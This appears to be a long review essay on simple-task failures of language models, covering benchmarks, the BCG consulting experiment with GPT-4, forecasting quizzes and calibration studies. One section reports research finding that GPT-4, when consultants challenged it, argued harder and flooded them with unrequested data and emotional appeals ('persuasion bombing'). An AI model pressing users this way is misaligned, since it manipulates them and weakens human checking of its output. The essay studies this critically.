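The fiction examples are harder to judge. Claude made a plain mistake in one story, where a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in its pocket and later touched the object as if she were still wearing the jacket. In another, Claude had two federal agents pose as health inspectors to enter a haunted hospital. Sotala thought this made no sense, since the agents could use their own authority, but a reader answered that real officers do sometimes pose as members of other agencies.

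### Would later success be "zero evidence"?

Sotala expected developers to fix the failures on his list. He wrote that if a future model passed all of them, this would provide "zero evidence" of its ability to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cope with new situations as flexibly as people do. His argument has four steps:

1. The tasks are so easy that, given everything else the models can do, one would expect them to succeed.
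2. The models have surely trained on many similar tasks, yet they fail.
3. Their training must therefore generalise poorly to tasks that differ a little from the ones they trained on.
4. An AGI must handle new tasks, so current methods won't produce one without some further breakthrough.

A developer could easily train a model to do any particular task on the list, so success wouldn't be evidence about the third step. Sotala expected language models to keep failing at *other* simple things. Unlike Taelin, he didn't predict that they would never solve his puzzles.

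Sotala treats failure as strong evidence that a model generalises poorly, but doesn't treat success as evidence that it generalises well. This may seem unfair, because if failing a test makes poor generalisation more likely, passing it under the same conditions must make it less likely. Sotala argues that publishing the list changes the conditions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model that generalises well passes an unpublished test 90% of the time, and one that generalises poorly passes 30% of the time. A pass then favours good generalisation by three to one. If the test is public and there is an even chance that the developer trains on it, which guarantees a pass, the pass rates become 95% and 65%, and a pass favours good generalisation by only about 1.5 to one.

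Publishing a test greatly weakens the evidence from a rerun, but that evidence is worthless only if the developer is certain to train on the test. OpenAI released o1 before Sotala published his puzzle, so o1 couldn't have been trained on the published puzzle, and its success deserves more weight than a success by a model from the following year.

The commenters' best objections concerned the second and third steps. Some objected that people generalise poorly too. Psychologists have found that students who learn to solve a puzzle often fail to recognise it when the names are changed. Another objection was that the sliding puzzle mainly tests memory for positions, which improves with each generation of models and can be handled perfectly by a program. A reader who solved the puzzle using only written text, as a model must, kept making mistakes and was just 80% confident of the answer. Sotala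 accepted that finding the shortest solution could be hard for people, but said that noticing an illegal move after someone points it out requires no mathematics.

In the post, Sotala was about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't alter the overall picture. He lowered this to 30% at most after a commenter argued that long reasoning gives models practice at noticing and correcting their own errors. Claude had often spotted its mistakes in the stories once he mentioned them, so he thought a model that routinely checked its writing for anything strange or contradictory might catch most of them.

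Commenters also disputed what the history showed. One thought it should make people cautious, because so many critics had named a limit that the next model passed. Sotala replied that one could equally say each new model had kept making the same sorts of reasoning errors. Both accounts fit the cycle Alexander had described. A prediction that models will always have *some* puzzling weakness is nearly impossible to refute unless it specifies how many weaknesses or how serious they will be.

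Sotala said he would change his view if generalisation again improved with model size at the rate it once had. A commenter was designing a test in which models experiment on randomly generated systems to work out their rules, so that the answers can't be in any training data. The same is true of new discoveries. Sotala had expected models to produce little "in the way of novel results", and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the 3-SAT algorithm of autumn 2026 contradict this, at least in mathematics and computer science. They don't settle whether models still fail at simple tasks that nobody has shown them, and testing that requires a large supply of new, easy, unpublished questions.

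### An exam of easy questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built such a collection at Google. They began with mistakes people shared on social media, sorted them by the skill involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

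The team kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of it, for example by changing the names or the layout of a picture. Four people tried each original question without a calculator or other tools, and the team discarded it if more than one of them got it wrong. A final check for ambiguous wording, wrong answers and unfaithful variants removed 115 of the remaining 251 families of questions. So nearly half the failures that reached this check were suspect as tests of the model, even though at least three of the four people had given the expected answer to each original question. The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the team keeps 432 of the questions private.

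Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models six tries at every question, without tools. The usual score is the proportion of single tries that are correct. Their stricter score estimates how often a model would get a whole family right in four tries at each of its four questions, or 16 correct answers in all. If a model gets one question right on *c* of its six tries, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

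C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from *c*. This gives 1 for six correct tries, one-third for five, one-fifteenth for four and zero for fewer. The family's score is the product for its four questions, so one wrong answer among 24 tries cuts it to a third.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
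| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models average 86% on the stricter score. Each got at least one right answer in every family, so none of the families is a reliable failure for them. They would pass every family by the standard of Alexander's bet, which required one success in ten.

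If the top five models' errors were random, their single-try scores would imply getting all 16 right only about 60% of the time. They did better because their errors clustered on certain questions. The clustering was most extreme for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was wrong on about 2% of tries, nearly all of them on questions it got wrong every time. Asking it the same question again would rarely reveal the mistake, but asking a variant might, because when one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four questions.

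The exam mostly avoids the contamination problem, since most of its questions are private and developers released 16 of the 18 models after the team had finished collecting questions. The high scores are therefore good evidence that newer models can do these types of task. They are weaker evidence of progress, because a single error by the weakest of the five earlier models could qualify a question for the exam. The low scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the team chose questions that had already caused errors.

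The label "easy for people" also needs qualifying. On the final set of original questions, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. They weren't asked to answer all four variants four times each, but if their mistakes were random, they would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time.

People and models found different things hard, however. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly because the models misjudged positions or directions or miscounted objects. That is partly because 58% of the exam's questions include a picture, but the models also did worse on those questions than on text-only ones. Longer reasoning barely helped with vision. Turning Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from low to high raised its strict score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its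 score on vision rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

The team gave people a larger set of questions before discarding any. People did best on vision and worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Across 19 types of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so anyone who checked only the answers to questions they found hard would tend to miss the models' errors.

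## The Boston Consulting Group experiment

People found most of the failures described so far by looking for them or checking the answer. In 2023 Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, worked with academics from Harvard and other business schools to find out what skilled people do with GPT-4 when it is wrong and nobody tells them. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues published the final results in March 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in the journal *Organization Science*.

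The 758 participants were about 7% of BCG's consultants who don't manage others, and most were early in their careers. BCG gave 385 of them 18 tasks about launching a new shoe, and the other 373 a business case with a right answer. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, to measure their starting ability. BCG then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after about half an hour of instruction in prompting. Because the assignment was random, any large difference between the groups probably comes from the tool and not from the kind of person who chooses to use it.

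The consultants used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, with default settings, through a chat tool that BCG had built on the API. They had good reason to try hard, because taking part counted towards their annual bonus unless they finished in the bottom 5%, and BCG told supervisors who had finished in the top 20%.

### Building a case that GPT-4 would get wrong

Senior BCG consultants wrote the business case, basing it on the kind the firm uses in job interviews. It concerned a fictional company, Kleding, with one brand each for men, women and children. Participants had up to an hour to write a memo of 500 to 750 words telling the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue, and how to improve that brand. They received notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results.

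The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion. In a hypothetical case, the figures might show one brand growing fastest, while a manager mentions in passing that the growth came from a single large order that won't recur. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews.

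The team tested and revised the case several times before the experiment, until GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and both documents. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) wrote that GPT-4 had "proved surprisingly capable", which made it hard to find a task that skilled consultants would consistently do better.

The case may not be a reliable failure in the sense used here. *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing by Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, describes it as a task chosen so that the AI couldn't reach the correct answer. BCG's own report, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), makes the weaker claim that the team made the case complex enough for GPT-4's *first* answer to be wrong. It adds that participants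 could also solve the case by prompting the model to think the problem through. The 2026 article doesn't say how often GPT-4 got the case right by itself, or how many times the team tried it.

### Fewer right answers in better memos

| Group | People | Chose the right brand | Average time | Coherence of the memo (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
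| GPT-4 and instruction | 125 | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Overall, the two groups with GPT-4 were right 65% of the time, 19 percentage points less often than the group without it. The article's abstract gives this gap as "19% less likely" to be correct, but the fall relative to the group without AI is 23%, the figure BCG uses. Rough 95% confidence intervals for the loss are 4 to 24 points for GPT-4 alone and 14 to 35 points for GPT-4 with instruction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Participants who had done best on the first task were only partly protected, with BCG reporting a 17% fall among them.

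The last column of the table shows marks from graders who didn't know the right answer and judged only how clear, persuasive and well supported each memo was. GPT-4 raised these marks whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Wrong memos written with its help scored about 7, after adjustment for differences between participants, while correct memos written without AI averaged just under 6. The comparison is rough because only 20 people in the group without AI got the case wrong. Still, a manager who chose between the memos by their arguments would often have preferred the wrong one.

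The name of this measure changed from "recommendation quality" in the working paper to "subjective coherence quality" in the article. The new name is a better description because a wrong recommendation can score well on the measure.

### Gains on the other 18 tasks

The shoe tasks ranged from proposing ten ideas for an underserved sport to dividing up the market, writing a press release and drafting an inspiring memo to employees. GPT-4 helped with all of them. The published gains in quality are smaller than those in the working paper, which many people still quote:

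| Gain with GPT-4 on the shoe tasks | 2023 working paper | 2026 publication |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, without instruction | 38% | 30% |
| Quality, with instruction | 42.5% | 34% |
| Quality, people in the lower half on the first task | 43% | 31% |
| Quality, people in the upper half on the first task | 17% | 11% |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Speed | 25.1% | 25.1% |

The revised figures for the two halves come from Harvard Business School. The main visible change is that three people graded each answer for the article, compared with two for the working paper. The average mark without AI rose from 4.1 to 4.4 out of 10. The results for the Kleding case didn't change.

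The size of the gain also depends on who grades the work. Graders trained in shoe design found gains of 36% and 39% when marking all 18 tasks, but 12% and 14% when judging only the creativity of individual shoe ideas. Every set of graders still preferred the work done with GPT-4.

The difference in improvement between the lower and upper halves probably exaggerates how much GPT-4 evens out ability. The researchers compared each person's score with GPT-4 to their earlier score on a task about drinks. Some people land in the lower half because they did unusually badly on that task, and they would tend to improve the second time without any help, while lucky people in the upper half would tend to do worse.

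On the shoe tasks, participants who kept more of GPT-4's text got better marks on average. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured how much each person kept by comparing their answer with the most similar reply in their chat and counting the character edits needed to turn one into the other. Many participants had changed only a few words. The higher marks may be partly because some had prompted carefully until the reply was good enough to keep. But at Kleding, accepting GPT-4's reply almost unchanged would have led to the wrong brand.

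### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this pattern a jagged technological frontier. Tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of the model's capability boundary. In One Useful Thing, Mollick compares the boundary to an invisible castle wall, with towers that jut out and stretches that fold inwards. GPT-4 could write a good sonnet, for example, but its attempts at a poem of exactly 50 words consistently came out too long or too short, which Mollick attributed to its working in tokens instead of words.

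The experiment illustrates this idea better than it tests it. The team designed the two sets of tasks to be similarly complex, but the shoe tasks were mostly open-ended writing and the case had one right answer. A simpler explanation might be that AI helps people more with creating things than with making decisions. The article cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of earlier experiments, which found this pattern. A stronger test would use many pairs of tasks that consultants had rated equally difficult before anyone tried them on GPT-4. *Humanity's First Exam*, in which people and models struggled with different types of question, comes closer to such a test.

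Dell'Acqua and colleagues sometimes use "frontier" to mean the limit of what the model can do, and sometimes to mean the line between tasks where people do better with AI and tasks where they do worse. These can differ, because a model's wrong answer does no harm if its users always notice the mistake. The Kleding case also had parts on both sides of the frontier, since GPT-4 weakened the recommendation but improved the writing.

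### How many consultants relied on it too much?

The researchers attribute the lost accuracy to over-reliance. In *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers’ productivity*, Somers quotes Dell'Acqua as saying that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". Many participants told BCG informally that they found GPT-4's reasons very convincing. Candelon and colleagues point out that the model produced those reasons after making its recommendation, so the recommendation wasn't based on them.

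The figures suggest that fewer consultants adopted GPT-4's choice than the description implies. If GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand, and consultants who didn't adopt its choice did as well as people without AI, the published results imply that about 16% of those without instruction and 29% of those with it adopted its choice. If GPT-4 was right 30% of the time, the shares rise to about 26% and 45%. Even then, most consultants with access to GPT-4 would have reached their own conclusion about the brand or corrected the model's.

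Random assignment shows that access to GPT-4 caused the loss, but not how. Some consultants may have accepted the recommendation without thinking. Others may have spent less time on the interview notes because they already had a draft. Still others may have read the notes properly but given up the right answer because GPT-4's output persuaded them it was wrong. The shorter working times are consistent with all three explanations.

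In an earlier experiment, Dell'Acqua isolated one possible cause, the quality of the tool. According to One Useful Thing, recruiters who used a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those who used a poor one or none. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". The article suggests that something similar may happen when a model does very well on neighbouring tasks. The BCG experiment couldn't test that directly because nobody who worked on Kleding had done the shoe tasks, though many may already have trusted ChatGPT.

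### Did the instruction make things worse?

The consultants who got the case wrong most often had been warned about GPT-4's weaknesses. The training covered good prompting, included a worked example, and let participants practise on the task they had just finished. Candelon and colleagues report that those assigned to the Kleding case also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and were told not to rely on it heavily for such problems. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 71% for people who used GPT-4 without the training.

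BCG wondered whether the training had made people overconfident about their ability to use GPT-4. The working paper offers some indirect support, because people who received instruction for the shoe tasks copied more of GPT-4's text. Dell'Acqua and colleagues thought these people might have trusted GPT-4 more, or that better prompts might have given them text worth keeping. People who spend half an hour learning how to get good answers from GPT-4 may also conclude that its answers are worth having, even when the instructor warns them about exceptions. Because the session combined prompting advice with a warning, the experiment can't show what a warning alone would do.

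The 11-point gap between the two groups might also be due to chance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues give it a *p*-value between 0.08 and 0.10, depending on which other factors they adjusted for. If the instruction made no difference, about one experiment in eleven would still show a gap at least this large in one direction or the other, which is above the usual threshold of one in twenty. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 1 point better with instruction to 22 points worse.

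The result therefore does not establish that teaching people to prompt made them less accurate. The same interval is strong evidence that the training did not protect them, since even its favourable end is an improvement of only one point. The instructed group also finished almost five minutes sooner than the group with GPT-4 alone, a difference less likely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.02).

### When consultants challenged GPT-4

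Some of the consultants questioned GPT-4's analysis. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 BCG consultants which found that GPT-4 responded to such challenges by arguing harder instead of reconsidering. It appealed to logic, its own credibility and the user's emotions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it flooded users with data and analyses they hadn't asked for. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

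This appears to be a closer look at the original experiment rather than a new one, because exactly 244 people used GPT-4 on the Kleding case. MIT Sloan quotes Hila Lifshitz, who worked on both studies, as concluding that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". She meant the common safeguard of having a person check a model's output before anyone acts on it. Her conclusion goes further than the evidence, since about two-thirds of these consultants still chose the right brand. Nobody randomly assigned consultants to challenge GPT-4, so the chats can't show whether those who challenged it would have done better if they hadn't.

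GPT-4 didn't always defend its answers, either. When Newman objected to its river-crossing answer, it apologised at once and then repeated the mistake. Whether it defended an answer or apologised for it was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. On the Kleding case, the interview notes were a better source than GPT-4.

The working paper describes a consultant who avoided the argument by choosing a brand himself, listing his reasons, and then asking GPT-4 to turn them into a memo. The researchers call people who divide the work this way Centaurs, and those who work with the model at every step Cyborgs. Harvard Business School reports that 14% of the consultants were Centaurs, and that Cyborgs risked having GPT-4 confidently confirm a wrong answer when they asked it to check its work. Centaurs could benefit from GPT-4's writing without depending on its analysis. But the consultants chose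 how they worked, so those who did the analysis themselves may already have been better at it.

### One case and one old model

A sample of 373 people gives a fairly precise estimate of how such consultants do on the Kleding case, but almost no information about how they would do on other cases. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge the limitation of testing only one task that GPT-4 fails.

The researchers had also chosen the task because GPT-4 failed at it, so the 19-point loss isn't an estimate of GPT-4's effect on consulting work in general, which depends on how common such tasks are. If one task in 20 resembled the Kleding case, there would be about one extra wrong answer per 100 tasks. Even that might outweigh GPT-4's benefits if the wrong answer decides where a company invests. The researchers had difficulty finding a suitable case, which suggests that such tasks were uncommon in the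 work BCG considered, but they didn't count how many candidates they rejected.

Other workers may respond differently. The article contrasts its results with an experiment by Otis and colleagues on small business owners in Kenya, in which AI advice helped the stronger performers while the weaker ones tended to do worse. BCG's consultants were also better able to do the case themselves, as 84% of the group without AI did. Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) describe a second BCG field experiment in *GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* and argue that generative AI also extends what workers can do. People who use a model for work they couldn't do alone get more from it, but are less able to recognise a wrong answer.

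The model is the most dated part of the experiment. The consultants probably used the original March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. The article, published three years later, reports no attempt at the Kleding case by a newer model, though the researchers note that a new model may bring any task inside the frontier. Reasoning models would probably be less likely to miss a detail in a few pages of interviews.

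A more accurate model may not reduce over-reliance if people behave like Dell'Acqua's recruiters and check a good tool less. Suppose a model is wrong on one task in 20 and its users catch half of its mistakes, so 2.5% of their answers are wrong. Now suppose a better model is wrong on one task in 100, but its users have come to trust it and catch only a tenth of its mistakes, so 0.9% of their answers are wrong. They are better off overall, but each mistake is almost twice as likely to go unnoticed.

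## Predicting failures and deciding what to check

If the BCG consultants could have predicted which tasks GPT-4 would get wrong, they would have known when to ignore it. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* is an online quiz that tests this skill. It asks players how likely the launch version of GPT-4 is to answer each of 28 questions correctly. Carlini (2023), a computer security researcher, released it in August after noticing that many people speak confidently about the limits of language models without knowing what current ones can do.

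The quiz scores players by log loss. If a player gave probability *q* to what actually happened, the loss is −ln *q*, and lower is better:

| Player's probability that GPT-4 succeeds | Loss if it succeeds | Loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.91 |

Under this rule, players do best by entering the probability they believe. A player who thinks GPT-4 has a 70% chance of succeeding should expect to lose 0.61 by entering 70%, 0.69 by entering 50%, and over 2 by entering 99.9%.

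One question asks for the capital of France. Two others concern noughts and crosses, and *chatGPT 4o Leaves Ethan Mollick in the Dust* (2025), a blog post, reproduces them from a passage by Mollick. One asks for O's best move on this board:

```
.  .  O
.  O  X
X  .  X
```

The other asks for a complete webpage that plays the game against a person and never loses. GPT-4 wrote the webpage in one go, but told O to play in the middle of the top row, which lets X win by completing the bottom row.

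Carlini's results page also shows each player the other players' average losses, which were 2.22 on the board question and 0.83 on the webpage question. One player's losses imply that they gave GPT-4 a 90% chance of finding the move and only a 71% chance of writing the webpage, which would be a sensible guess about a person.

Over all 28 questions, players' losses averaged about 1.40. Their average loss was below 0.69, the loss from always entering 50%, on only two questions: the capital of France and a piece of calculus. One wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence adds as much loss as ten answers at 50%, so these averages don't show that most players did worse than 0.69. On one of the two results pages available, three wrong answers at 99.9% confidence account for 60% of the player's total loss. Carlini asked visitors for questions that reveal "surprising capabilities or weaknesses", so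 the quiz is probably harder to predict than ordinary work.

### Forecasts made before GPT-4 came out

In 2022, users of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, tried to predict GPT-4's failures before they could test it. The thread, *What’s the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won’t be Able to Do*, asked for the simplest task that would defeat it. Some of the forecasts came with probabilities:

| GPT-4 won't be able to... | Confidence | What happened |
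|---|---|---|
| play a new game as complex as chess as well as a human beginner | about 90% | Probably right |
| reliably count how often a word occurs in a sentence, beyond single digits | over 60% | Probably right |
| say what today's date is | about 90% | Right for the model alone, wrong if the software puts the date in the prompt |
| contribute to "the core cognitive tasks involved in AI programming" | 95% | Too vague to score |

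Nobody seems to have run the exact test in the first row, but GPT-4 had trouble with Carlini's question about noughts and crosses, a much simpler game. Somani (2024) won every game of it against GPT-4o and Claude Opus, although both models seemed to understand the rules and the aim. The evidence on counting comes from a similar task, in which GPT-4 correctly counted Arkoudas's 27 negation signs in three of ten chats. Under Carlini's scoring rule, a correct forecast receives a penalty of 0.11 at 90% confidence and 0.51 at 60%.

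Another user predicted that GPT-4 would be unable to explain how chess would change if pawns could move up to six squares on their first move. A good answer had to name an effect that wasn't immediately obvious and give a plausible reason for it. Someone then got what they considered a good answer from GPT-3, the model then available, by explaining in the prompt why vaguer answers wouldn't count. The apparent limit was therefore partly due to how GPT-3 had been prompted.

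The most useful forecast named a cause of failure, so it could be applied to other tasks, unlike a forecast about a single task. Its writer expected GPT-4 to miss a rare cue when everything around it was ordinary. The example was a review of a pleasant café that mentions in passing that the place is full of bees. The writer thought a human writing the next review would surely mention the bees, but another user doubted that, so the example was imperfect. Still, the same kind of failure appeared the following year in Newman's river-crossing puzzle, where GPT-4 missed one altered rule in a familiar story.

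Forecasts also need to be specific enough to be proven wrong. One LessWrong user defined correct play at Battleship as making only legal moves and never firing at the same square twice, which anybody could check. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complained that people prefer claims like "AIs can never reason", which nothing can refute. He wrote roughly 30 questions with definite answers and offered to email people each January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their predictions.

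### What people infer from one answer

Most users form an impression of what else the model can do from a few answers, without writing down a forecast. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these impressions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from school subjects and law to logic puzzles.

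With randomly paired questions, most people didn't change their estimate. The team therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used it to choose most of the later pairs. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT identified the one that had about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was correct. GPT-4, given ten examples, was right 64% of the time.

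According to BERT's predictions, a wrong answer changes people's expectations more often than a right one (46% against 32% of the time). If a model gets a simple question about colours wrong, people expect it to fail at chemistry too, but a right answer about colours doesn't make them expect success at chemistry. This reasoning works for judging people, who usually learn easy things first. It works less well for a model that can write a noughts-and-crosses program but can't find the square it needs to block to stop its opponent from winning.

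People also expected too much of a model after seeing some of its correct answers. Those who saw a model solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B, an open model, solved the economics problem and got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly identified one footballer's position after a series of swaps, then got another's wrong in an almost identical question.

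Vafa and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how such mistakes can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose a user has ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The user sees that A is limited and gives it only the arithmetic, so it gets ten right and none wrong. After seeing B do some multivariable calculus, the user gives it all 30 questions, and it gets 20 right and ten wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with A.

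To look for this effect in real models, the team supposed that trusting a wrong answer is α times as bad as missing a right one. Someone who believes the model has probability *b* of being right should then use its answer when *b* is greater than α(1 − *b*), which means when *b* is greater than α/(1 + α). At α = 1 this threshold is 50%, and at α = 99 it is 99%. The scores below measure how well people's estimated beliefs matched each model's successes and failures, with 1 as a perfect match:

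| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models tested at the 50% and 90% thresholds, and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

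The evidence for that reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers. On average, they gave wrong answers from GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right, and wrong answers from Alpaca about 61%. With 500 sampled pairs of questions, a gap that small could easily be chance. The score also doesn't account for GPT-4 making fewer mistakes in total, so it doesn't show that anyone would be safer with Alpaca. It does suggest that people were no better at spotting GPT-4's weak points than those of a much worse model.

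### Mistakes on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether users can safely check the hard questions and trust the answers to easy ones. They gave 32 models, including two versions of GPT-4, tasks such as addition, anagrams, geography and science questions, each in 15 different wordings. They estimated each question's difficulty from what people expected to find hard, and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning that the model didn't really answer.

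Within each task, models usually did worse on the questions people thought were harder, so difficulty is some guide to what to check. But in most tasks, models still got some of the easiest questions wrong. The clearest exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty. Errors on easy questions can surprise users. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails at "Add 3913 and 92", then gives the right answer to "3913 + 92 =".

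Zhou and colleagues compared questions within a task, so their results are compatible with *Humanity's First Exam*, in which people and models struggled with different types of question. A longer sum is riskier than a shorter one, but a user can't infer from this whether sums are riskier than anagrams.

Older models often avoided questions by giving replies that made no sense as answers, so users could at least tell that the model had failed. GPT-4 almost never did this, but often gave plausible wrong answers instead. Models also did not avoid hard questions more often than easy ones.

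Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether answers were correct. People seldom accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to many of the anagrams, which anyone can check by comparing letters. On the other tasks, they accepted wrong answers too often for any level of difficulty to be safe. Most participants weren't experts, so specialists might catch more errors. The study left out reasoning models and models with tools. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples can't show how common the failures are.

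### Predicting success one question at a time

Researchers have since tried to automate these predictions. They usually start by asking a model the same question several times and recording how often it is right. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) uses five tries per question. Five tries give only a rough measure, since a model that is right 90% of the time will get all five right only 59% of the time. The paper treats each translation of a problem separately, because a model may solve it in one language and fail in another.

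*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes predictors that use a model's internal activity before it begins to answer. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) similarly trains a predictor for questions that come with documents, estimating the chance of a right answer from the question and the documents. The same documents may be enough for one model and not for another, depending on what each learned in training.

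Users of commercial models can't see the models' internal activity, but they can record which prompts a model gets right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains a predictor on such records, then uses it to predict whether the same model will get a new prompt right. Sanfilippo had done this informally when he learned from experience not to trust GPT-4 with system programming.

Such records need to come from the same kind of task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's accuracy could vary greatly even between tasks built from the same dataset, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another. Models' ratings of their own skill at a task were a comparatively unreliable guide to how well they would do.

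### When the model says it is sure

Checking would be easier if the model could flag which of its answers need it. A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels.

Models tend to overestimate their chances on tasks they haven't tried. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could do. In another experiment, models chose whether to accept contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, with tasks selected so that each model could do about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept only about half of the contracts. GPT-4.1 kept accepting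 too many and made almost no profit. On longer jobs, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

Confidence after answering also varies between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked how sure they were of each answer. They used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence therefore scores 0.81, and a right one 0.01. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence each time averages 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and a minute per question. Five models scored worse than the guesser, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst at 0.367.

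Stated confidence may be a better guide to correctness in reasoning models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the real chance of being right for five reasoning models, and 0.48 for the others. But a model can have a high correlation and still be overconfident. If its stated confidence were 90% when its chance of being right was 60%, and 95% when its chance was 65%, the correlation would be perfect, but the model would overstate its chances by 30 percentage points each time.

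The question for a user is how much more often the model sounds sure when it is right than when it is wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on financial questions whose answers were scattered among irrelevant documents. These are the results for two of the models:

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90 or more | 81 | 89% |
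| Claude Fable 5 | under 90 | 37 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 90 or more | 118 | 81% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | under 90 | 5 | 20% |

A user who checked only the answers with a stated confidence below 90 would have checked 37 of Fable's answers and found 14 of its 23 mistakes. With GPT-5.6-sol, the same rule would have found four of 26 mistakes. That model stated a confidence of at least 90 for 99% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, so high confidence was little evidence that an answer was right. Some of the apparent errors were correct answers marked wrong because they were written in an unexpected form. Across all six models in the study, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but this fell to about 50% under a provisional revision of the marking.

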